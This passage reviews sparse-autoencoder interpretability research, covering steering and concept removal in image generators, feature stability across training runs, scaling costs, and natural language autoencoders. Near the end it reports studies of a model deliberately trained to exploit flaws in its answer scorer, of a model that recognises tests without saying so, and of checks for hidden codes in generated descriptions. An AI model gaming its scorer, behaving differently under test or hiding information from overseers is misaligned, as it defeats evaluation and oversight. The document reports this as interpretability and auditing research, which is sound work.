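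For a more systematic test, they used 296 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a cute pig and a cute bunny. They generated the two pictures for each pair from the same noise and located the animals. They then subtracted some of the strongest bunny latents from the bunny picture and added pig latents in their place. A good edit makes the picture fit the pig prompt better while changing little else.

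Surkov and colleagues compared transferring latents with transferring neurons and with transferring the blocks' whole contribution at the animal's location, without an autoencoder. Latents gave a better balance between the intended change and other changes in eight of the nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere. The direct transfer was still highly effective, and the results for latents approached it as the researchers transferred more of them. The advantage of latents is therefore that a user can transfer part of a concept, not that they make new edits possible. The study did not test rewriting the prompt as an alternative.

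In this test, the selection procedure rarely chose latents from the composition block, although these had strong effects when the researchers used them by hand. This may be because the two prompts in each pair usually describe similar compositions, so that block has little to change.

### A larger generator and a cheaper dictionary

Steering was more limited in FLUX.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found that a latent usually had the expected effect only if the prompt was related to it. A latent for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at every step caused visible flaws, so they steered only during the first five of seven steps. Subtracting a latent could remove only small details. They did not compare steering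 with other ways of changing the picture.

The dependence on the prompt suggests that later layers can adjust a picture more easily than they can replace its subject. It also means that a latent with no effect on one prompt may have a strong effect on another, so tests with a single prompt can miss what a latent does.

Shabalin and colleagues also built dictionaries with ITDA, a method that goes through real activations and adds one to the dictionary whenever the existing entries reconstruct it badly. This takes minutes and requires no autoencoder training, and each entry can be traced to the image patch it came from. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the autoencoders did. An AI model recognised ITDA entries and autoencoder features from descriptions about equally well, and generally recognised both better than MLP neurons.

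But ITDA mostly found general properties such as colours and textures, while the autoencoders found more concrete objects such as hats and faces. Objects may be more useful to someone who wants to edit a picture, but the researchers steered only with autoencoder latents, so they did not establish whether this difference matters for steering.

### Removing a concept from a generator

A developer may want a generator to stop producing a particular object or an artist's style. *SAeUron* (2025) does this without retraining the generator. It identifies latents associated with the unwanted concept and multiplies their strengths by a negative number, which pushes the activation away from the concept. The same settings worked for every style, but each object needed separate settings.

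*SAeUron* tests whether a concept has been removed by running a classifier on pictures generated from prompts for that concept. A ruined picture also passes this test, because the classifier will not recognise anything in it. The evaluation therefore also checks overall picture quality and whether the generator can still produce other concepts, both of the same kind and of other kinds. After a style is removed, for example, the classifier should still recognise other styles and all the objects.

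Removing one concept can damage others that share something with it. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) shows that when *SAeUron* removes dogs in a cartoon style, flowers in that style get worse too. A likely reason is that some of the selected latents represent the shared style. The 2026 paper trains autoencoders to keep such concepts apart, since the ordinary training objective rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the latents separate them.

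The opposite problem occurs when a dictionary splits a concept among many latents, because removing only some of them leaves part of the concept behind. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (*SAEmnesia*, 2025) use labels during training to tie each concept to one latent. They report a 9.22% improvement over the best earlier autoencoder method at removing objects, and a 28.4% improvement in accuracy when removing nine objects one after another. Labels thus help with removal when the developer already knows what to remove.

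Even well-chosen latents may be better for finding an object than for removing it. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) used latents from *SAeUron* and *SAEmnesia* to mark the patches that contained an unwanted object. The marked area was scattered while the picture was still mostly noise, but it tightened around the object as the picture became clearer. In the paper's examples, steering with the latents sometimes left visible flaws or corrupted the whole picture. Replacing the marked patches and a margin around them removed the object more cleanly and preserved the picture's style.

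## Whether another training run finds the same features

Steering can show that a latent's direction affects the model, but another training run might not produce that latent. An autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and the researcher chooses how many latents it has. If the latents are the model's own units, training with a new seed should find mostly the same ones, and training with more latents should add new ones while leaving the old ones mostly unchanged. Otherwise, two auditors of the same image model could work from different lists of concepts, each missing something important that the other includes.

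### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary may have one latent for dogs, while a larger one may have separate latents for greyhounds, poodles and other breeds, and none for dogs in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some examples it should cover. For example, a "dog" latent may be active on every breed except dalmatians, which have their own latent.

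Training for sparsity encourages such gaps. The dalmatian latent's direction can include the dog direction, so this latent can reconstruct a dalmatian by itself, and activating the dog latent as well would only make the description less sparse. The dog latent would look correct when tested on labradors and terriers, but a search for dogs that relied on it would miss every dalmatian.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in language models, using the first letter of a word as the concept because the right answer is always clear. To detect splitting, the researchers trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. Adding a second latent improved the probe a lot for "L" but hardly at all for "N", so the dictionary had split "L". Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. ImageNet's hundred or so kinds of dog would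 allow a similar test on image models.

### How much two runs overlap

Dictionaries list their latents in an arbitrary order, so researchers have to pair up the latents from two dictionaries before comparing them. The usual method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity between the latents' directions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether another training run finds the same features in language models. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched those of a single latent in the other autoencoder with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents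 were shared. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

Even across nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss concepts that people would recognise.

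In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. The overlap was higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were half as large, and only the decoder directions had to match. With more training, the share of latents that almost never reappeared fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%.

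Removing the unstable latents did less damage to the language model than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they were active. The unstable latents also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the runs captured the same information but divided it differently. In an artificial test, features confined to a shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always reappeared. Curved shapes, such as the circle of edge orientations, could also make features reappear less often.

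Image models show similar instability. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on DINOv2 with four different seeds. After pairing directions across runs, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.54 for TopK and 0.71 for ReLU with an L1 penalty. The TopK average could mean that half the concepts reappear and half are new, which is how they interpret it as a first approximation, or that every direction has turned by about 57 degrees. ReLU autoencoders were also more stable than TopK in the language-model studies, but they reconstructed the activations less well in both GPT-2 and DINOv2.

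### When similar latents have different effects

Two latents can have similar directions and still be active on different parts of a picture, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing each one. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, which covered two layers of DINOv2, one layer of the image encoder SigLIP and two dictionary sizes. Li removed a latent, separately removed its partner from another run, and measured how each removal changed the encoder's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. A second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

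Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners. Removing a latent can therefore have nearly the same effect in two dictionaries.

Li's analysis also shows that the usual similarity threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where the latents are removed, before later layers process the change, the relative error is

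1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

Here *c* is the similarity of the two directions, *ρ* is the similarity of the latents' strengths across all patches, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose *c* = 0.7 and both latents are always active together in fixed proportion, so *ρ* = 1. The smallest possible error is then 0.51, at *r* = 0.7, which is about twice the limit of 0.25. To get below the limit, *c* times *ρ* must be at least 0.87. A rule based on this error was wrong about whether a pair would pass at most 1.3% of the time, so latents that only just count as "the same" in other studies would rarely be interchangeable. However, Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 pictures, and more data might have made the runs agree better.

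### What larger dictionaries change

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary could be "canonical", meaning unique, complete and made of units that cannot be broken down further. They mainly studied eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test whether a small dictionary was complete, the researchers inserted latents from a larger one into it. If a latent improved the reconstruction, the small dictionary had been missing something. If it made the reconstruction worse, the small dictionary already covered the same information, so the combined dictionary added it twice. Latents without a close counterpart in the small dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including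 one for the phrase "make sure".

The missing latents show only that small dictionaries are incomplete. But Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger dictionaries that seemed to combine several latents from smaller ones, as "red circle" combines a colour and a shape. To break such latents into parts, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a latent's parts, an AI model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

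This is good evidence that the directions share components, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is not a unit in the language model. A model might store similar things in similar directions and still use each direction separately. The second autoencoder also explained only 55% of the variation between directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task.

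### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much autoencoders need to learn to score well on standard tests. They trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values, and in another, the encoder weights did. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more.

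The soft-frozen autoencoders performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. With JumpReLU, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained ones. With BatchTopK, an AI model given descriptions of the latents was 88% accurate at identifying which texts activated them, compared with 90%. The soft-frozen autoencoders also matched the fully trained ones at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

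Completely fixed decoder directions did clearly worse on most of these tests, explaining only 58% of the variance in one. But in one comparison that limited the probe to a single latent, they matched the fully trained version at 70% accuracy. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

An autoencoder can still learn a good deal when its directions are soft-frozen. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature of the model, whereas two random directions in this layer would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders themselves. In vision, Klotz and colleagues found that edited pictures did distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

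The experiment also suggests a reason why runs with different seeds seem to learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions stay fairly close to their random starts even in ordinary training. Suppose two runs learn the same feature, but each run's direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its own start and only 0.6 to the feature. The two directions then have a similarity of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a seed comparison would count them as unrelated. This would also help explain why longer training increases the overlap between runs.

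### A theory of fixed units

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that fixed units could exist even though dictionaries differ. They assume that a model builds each activation from a few items on a fixed, very long list of "atomic features". Most dictionaries are much too small to hold the whole list, but Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a good dictionary still recovers the atomic features most common in its training data, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them.

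They illustrate the idea with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". This shortens descriptions of the pair, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" describe the same things more briefly.

The proof assumes that the strengths of features vary independently. It therefore doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which training for sparsity favoured combinations such as "red circle", because every colour and shape in that example had a strength of 1. If an image instead has red at strength 2 and circle at strength 1, the combined latent can at best reconstruct each at 1.5, which leaves a tenth of the activation's squared length unexplained. Whether the proof applies to an image model depends on how often the strengths of its features vary independently.

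The theorem guarantees that a dictionary with *m* latents recovers any feature *i* for which

*pᵢ* ≥ *C* × (*p*ₘ₊₁ + *p*ₘ₊₂ + …)

Here *pᵢ* is how often the feature occurs, the sum covers every feature rarer than the *m* most common, and *C* is an unspecified constant. This guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of *m*, which is about 360 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, before allowing for the unknown constant. Simulations recovered many more. The theorem also requires training to come close to the best possible loss, which may not happen. In the artificial tests of Korznikov and colleagues, most designs fell well short even when the dictionary had exactly the right size.

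Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers. For each model, they trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. When the researchers applied principal component analysis to the same collections, the resulting sets of directions mostly shared almost none and never more than 15%.

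The theory also predicts that a general latent can split as the dictionary grows, then return as it grows further. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. A dictionary with room for one latent will learn a general pet latent. With room for two, it will instead learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, so the general latent should return. Peng and colleagues found an example with first letters. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with *a*" was active on words with different beginnings.

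| Latents in the dictionary | *ah-* | *ab-* | *ap-* | *as-* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The larger dictionaries also had more active latents per text, up to 128 instead of 32. When the researchers allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip in the middle disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which would also fit the finding that sparser dictionaries have more absorption. Making a dictionary larger without allowing more active latents could then worsen both splitting and absorption.

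These results are the best evidence so far for fixed units, but the matching threshold of 0.7 is low enough that a mixture of two features can count as a match for either. For example, if the "pet" and "dog" directions are perpendicular and equally long, their sum has a similarity of 0.71 to each. Some of the 70% may be such mixtures. The overlap between sizes also doesn't test whether different seeds agree. Almost all the evidence comes from text embeddings, although one of the models also accepts images, and some of its colour latents responded to text, colour codes and pictures.

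### Tying latents to real activations

Fel and colleagues designed a remedy for image models, the archetypal autoencoder. Each of its decoder directions must be a weighted average of real activations, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, whereas an ordinary decoder direction can point anywhere in activation space, including places where no image's activation would be. Since 250 million activations are too many to average over, the researchers first used clustering to reduce them to 32,000 typical ones, called centroids. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from these averages.

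On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained almost as much variance as TopK. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each object had a latent that was active exactly when that object was present. Archetypal autoencoders scored about 95% and TopK 81%. The TopK score is close to the 80% that always answering "absent" would get when a collage shows four of 20 possible objects.

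However, a simpler explanation for the higher stability is that different runs begin from the same place, because the published code starts each direction at one of the centroids. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) tested this by giving an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same start without the archetypal constraint. Its runs agreed more closely than those of the full archetypal version. On DINOv2, the mismatch between runs was 0.068 for this autoencoder, 0.243 for the full archetypal version, and 0.433 for an ordinary autoencoder with a random start.

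Runs that start from the same place tend to end up in similar places, so their agreement is weak evidence that the features are real. This criticism does not apply to the collage test, which does not depend on agreement between runs, though starting from the centroids may have improved its results too. *Beyond SAEs* tries to make runs more consistent in another way, by computing each input's latent strengths through optimisation instead of with a simple encoder.

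### One dictionary for three models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for concepts that several image models share. They trained one autoencoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations, and used the resulting latent strengths to reconstruct the activations of all three. A latent for something only one model represents does little to help reconstruct the other two models' activations.

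The researchers scored each latent on how evenly it was used across the three models, from 0 if it was active in only one to 1 if it was active equally often in all three. More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1. Another group scored around 0.6, which is about the score for a latent active equally often in two models and never in the third. A few latents were active only in DINOv2, including the perspective latents for which Ferrando and colleagues later found apparent counterparts elsewhere.

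Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the most widely shared concepts are the most important. Among latents that were often active in all three models at once, how often they were active together had a correlation of 0.89 with importance. But the researchers measured importance by a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction. Latents that are active more often have a larger average contribution and more chances to be active in all three models at once, so part of the correlation follows from how the researchers measured importance and sharing.

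Training on several models also changes which concepts the dictionary contains. Only 23% to 38% of the universal latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.5 in an autoencoder trained on one of the models alone. The rest may be real concepts that separate training missed, or compromises that suit all three models without describing any exactly. Even two ordinary runs on the same model differ considerably, so comparing each universal dictionary with one from a second universal run would help show how much of the difference comes from joint training.

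### What agreement could prove

A method can give the same answer every time and still identify the wrong units. Principal component analysis finds the same directions each time it is run on the same data, but those directions change when the data change. An autoencoder with a fixed seed is just as repeatable. If colours and shapes always had the same strength, every run might list combinations such as "red circle" instead of "red" and "circle" separately.

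Disagreement between two runs does not prove that their latents are wrong either. If a model has 200,000 features and each dictionary has room for 30,000, both runs could find only real features and still share few of them.

Agreement between training runs is still better evidence than a plausible description. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. AI-written descriptions of the latents could still score well, but the share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply. The agreement between runs on the real GPT-2 must therefore depend on something the model learned in training.

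Agreement between separately trained models would be stronger evidence, because neither model can influence the other. Peng and colleagues compared the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models and found about 11,000 latents, or 8%, active on largely the same texts. But two models can also share a pattern because it is common in the data. If nearly every photograph of a fish includes the angler's fingers, dictionaries for several image models may all contain a single latent for fish and fingers together, and removing it may have a similar effect in each model.

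## Whether the method keeps up as models grow

Training several dictionaries to see which latents reappear multiplies the computation the method needs. This matters because one of the main arguments for label-free discovery is that it can grow with computing power, while human annotation cannot. That claim is easier to judge if we split the work into five steps: collecting activations, training the dictionary, naming the latents, checking the names, and finding the few latents that matter for a given question.

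### What each step costs

Researchers collect activations by running the frozen model once on each picture and storing the results. The computation required grows with the size of the model and the number of pictures, but each picture supplies many activations. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, DINOv2 produced about 261 per picture, so ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures gave roughly 340 million. The researchers went through them 50 times during training.

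The computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder is proportional to the number of latents times the number of activations processed. Autoencoders with more latents also need more activations. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the activations needed before training levelled off grew as the number of latents to the power of 0.65. Doubling the number of latents therefore took about 1.6 times as many activations and 3.1 times as much computation.

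Some designs need less computation. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the dictionary into 8 or 64 smaller "experts" and sends each activation to only one of them. On GPT-2, this often reached the same error with about a tenth of the computation, but it reconstructed activations less well than an ordinary TopK autoencoder with the same number of latents.

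Naming latents by hand becomes too slow as their number grows. At one minute per latent, naming 100,000 would take about 1,700 hours, or nearly ten months of full-time work. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) instead used a language model to describe what 40 short passages that activated a latent had in common. They estimated the cost at $200 per million latents. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports a similar cost with a small language model and about $3,000 per million with a larger one.

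The cost of naming a latent does not include checking that the name is right. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes a name, writes texts to test it, measures the latent's response and revises the name, repeating the cycle four times. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, has an AI judge repeatedly try to spot the example that does not belong with the others. Judging 2,048 latents this way would cost roughly $420.

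| Method | Per latent | For 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| A person looks at the latent | 1 minute | 1,700 hours |
| An AI model writes a name | $0.0002 | $20 |
| An AI agent tests and revises the name | $0.006 to $0.13 | $600 to $13,000 |
| An AI judge runs repeated tests | $0.21 | $20,500 |

At $20 an hour, the person would cost about $33,000, more than a thousand times as much as automatic naming. The most expensive check costs about 60% as much as the person but is far more thorough than a one-minute look. None of these prices is for image models, whose latents probably cost more to name because a picture usually takes many more tokens than a short passage.

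Larger dictionaries also make it harder to check descriptions of latents. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" can score well on a common test because it covers every case in which the latent is active, even though it also covers many in which the latent is inactive. They expect such mistakes to get worse as latents become more specific.

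Finding enough examples to name a rare latent also takes more data. When Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens of text for examples, about 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 were active 200 times or fewer, compared with about 10% in a dictionary of 16,000.

Checking only latents that reappear in other training runs would reduce the protein study's bill from $420 to $43, not counting the cost of training the other dictionaries. It would also discard any meaningful latent that only one run had found.

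Finding the latents behind a particular output takes comparatively little compute. The direct method switches off each active latent in turn, which requires one run of the model per latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* instead estimates all the effects at once from how a small change in each latent would alter the output. These estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of switching latents off.

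Researchers can save money by naming only the most important items in a dictionary. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose dictionary covers every layer of a language model. In a small Llama model, a prompt activated items from this dictionary 4,188 times on average. At the paper's price of about 2.35 cents each, interpreting all of them would cost $98 per prompt, while interpreting the top 100 would cost $2.35.

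This shortcut works only when there is an output to explain. An auditor checking whether a model contains anything unexpected has no output to start from, so has to examine the whole list.

### Millions of latents for language models, thousands for image models

In 2023, it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on anything larger than a tiny language model. In 2024, Anthropic trained three of them, the largest with 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations that same year.

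The number of latents can be misleading because some are dead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that about 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, which left around 12 million live ones. OpenAI's dictionary had half as many latents, but only 7% were dead, so it had about 15 million live ones.

Some of the extra latents split concepts that smaller dictionaries already had. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Other latents were new, such as a group for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

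Dictionaries for image models are much smaller than the one for GPT-4. The CLIP autoencoders in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* each had 65,536 latents, and Daujotas's had 163,840, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4's. Olson and colleagues trained autoencoders with a total of 491,520 latents across all the layers of DINOv2. Only 593 of those latents scored above 0.75 on a measure of how well a latent captures a general category, but just 6 random directions and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original coordinates scored that high.

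The difference in size may only reflect that most image encoders are far smaller than GPT-4. But dictionaries will have to grow with the models. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of active latents, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that each increase in dictionary size reduced the error less than it did for smaller models.

### Size, sparsity and error

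Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries. With *n* latents, of which *k* are active at once, the error is

*L*(*n*, *k*) = *A*(*k*) × *n*^(−*α*(*k*)) + *B*(*k*)

The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows, and *α* determines how fast. The second part, *B*, does not depend on the number of latents, so it is a floor that no dictionary can get below without activating more latents at once. Putting their fitted numbers into the formula gives the share of variance left unexplained:

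| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows are extrapolated from the formula, not measured, because they go far beyond the sizes that the researchers trained. With 32 active latents, each doubling of the dictionary removes only about 11% of the part of the error that can still shrink. Starting from 131,072 latents, allowing four times as many to be active reduces the error more than making the dictionary eight times larger. But a description with more active latents is harder to read, and the formula stops working as *k* approaches the number of dimensions.

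*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* is named after the part of the activation that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Nobody knows exactly why reconstruction error has a floor. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise with no pattern. The difference matters because an auditor can ignore noise but not a concept that the model stores as a curve or a region.

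The formula was fitted at only one layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examines how the fit varies between layers and connects the differences to curved shapes in the layers' activations. If that is right, part of the error floor comes from the assumption that features are single directions, and more computing power will not remove that part.

The benefit of a larger dictionary also depends on having enough data. Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries steadily reduced the error on the everyday scenes in COCO. On the much smaller collection of bird photographs, the error of two of the designs rose as the dictionary grew, probably because the larger dictionaries fitted peculiarities of the training pictures that did not recur in the test pictures.

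### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but researchers at Anthropic found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they looked at 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common ones usually had a latent and rare ones did not.

A dictionary with *N* live latents had an even chance of containing a concept that appeared about once in every *N* tokens, or slightly less often. This cutoff is around one appearance in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with 12 million live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance of being included.

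That is 83 times as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary had. If the training data has to grow in proportion, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests, training would take about 7,000 times as much computation. If the data grows at the slower rate OpenAI measured, it would take about 1,500 times as much. Even for a vision transformer with 768-number activations, a dictionary of a billion latents would have about 1.5 trillion weights, while the transformer has fewer than 100 million.

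A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But an auditor reading the list of latents will not see the city there, and might not think of the combination.

The same limit applies to pictures. A concept that appears in one picture in a million occurs about once in ImageNet, probably too rarely for an autoencoder to learn a latent for it, however large the dictionary is. Researchers can collect more pictures of a particular subject, as Joseph and colleagues did with birds and portraits. This helps when they already suspect that the subject is important, but label-free discovery is most useful for finding concepts they wouldn't think to look for.

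### How much performance a reconstruction loses

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from the dictionary of 16 million latents. This preserved 98.2% of the model's performance by the usual measure, but the altered model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

Both can be true because they compare the same rise in loss with different things. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.18 with the reconstruction and to 12 when the activation is set to zero. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.18, compared with 10 for zeroing, so it preserves 98.2% of the activation's effect on the loss. But suppose also that lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.0 takes ten times as much training computation. The same 0.18 then cancels the benefit of nine tenths of the model's training computation.

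The damage looks larger when measured as equivalent computation because most of a language model's training computation goes into small reductions in loss near the end, which a reconstruction can easily undo. This measure is fairer for questions about very capable systems, since the late improvements may include the abilities that distinguish a leading model from its predecessor. But it doesn't show which abilities the reconstruction damages. GPT-4 with a reconstructed layer may make different mistakes from a smaller model with the same average loss.

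The figure covers only one layer, and replacing several at once would probably do more damage. Researchers could make a similar estimate for image models by comparing a CLIP model that runs on reconstructed activations with CLIP models trained on less data. This would be more informative than comparing it with a model whose activations are zeroed.

### Autoencoders that write sentences

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what AI models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Research groups have responded differently. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, while Anthropic was still developing new versions of them in June 2026 (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). Anthropic has also developed a label-free method that doesn't use a dictionary.

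Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to explain a third. The "verbalizer" receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The "reconstructor" reads only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

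*L* = ‖*x* − *R*(*V*(*x*))‖²

where *V*(*x*) is the verbalizer's description of the activation *x*, and *R* turns the description back into an activation. This is the same reconstruction error that sparse autoencoders minimise. Both methods force the activation through a form that people can examine, either a few latents or a short text, and neither needs a person to list concepts first.

The researchers first train both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. The reconstructor then learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to good reconstructions more likely. The share of variance explained rises from 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6–0.8. It grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain requires several times as much training.

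The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text that still improved the reconstruction. To check for hidden codes in the finished version, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

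Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote any, even before the prompt contained an obvious clue. The team therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

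The descriptions also suggested that the model often recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports this for 26% of problems in a popular programming test and less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check such figures directly, but when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests they tried.

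One test directly compared sparse autoencoders with natural language autoencoders. AI agents audited a Claude model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The agents had to discover that this tendency explained dozens of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. With natural language autoencoders, they succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the data that had taught the model this tendency. They succeeded less than 3% of the time without natural language autoencoders, even with other interpretability tools.

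The sparse autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the flaws in the scoring system, because its training data did not include the documents that described them. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained knowledge of the flaws. This may be an advantage for rare concepts, although a success rate of 15% leaves most audits unsolved.

The descriptions' main weakness is that they are often wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which did not fall with training. For example, a description of a text about a Korean dynasty might name a historical source that does not appear in the text. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

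*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that explained variance compares one activation with another and does not test whether any claim is true. As the Korean example shows, a false claim on the right subject can still help the reconstructor. One remedy is to use texts with known properties that the model does not normally mention. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with the age of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of people writing in English.

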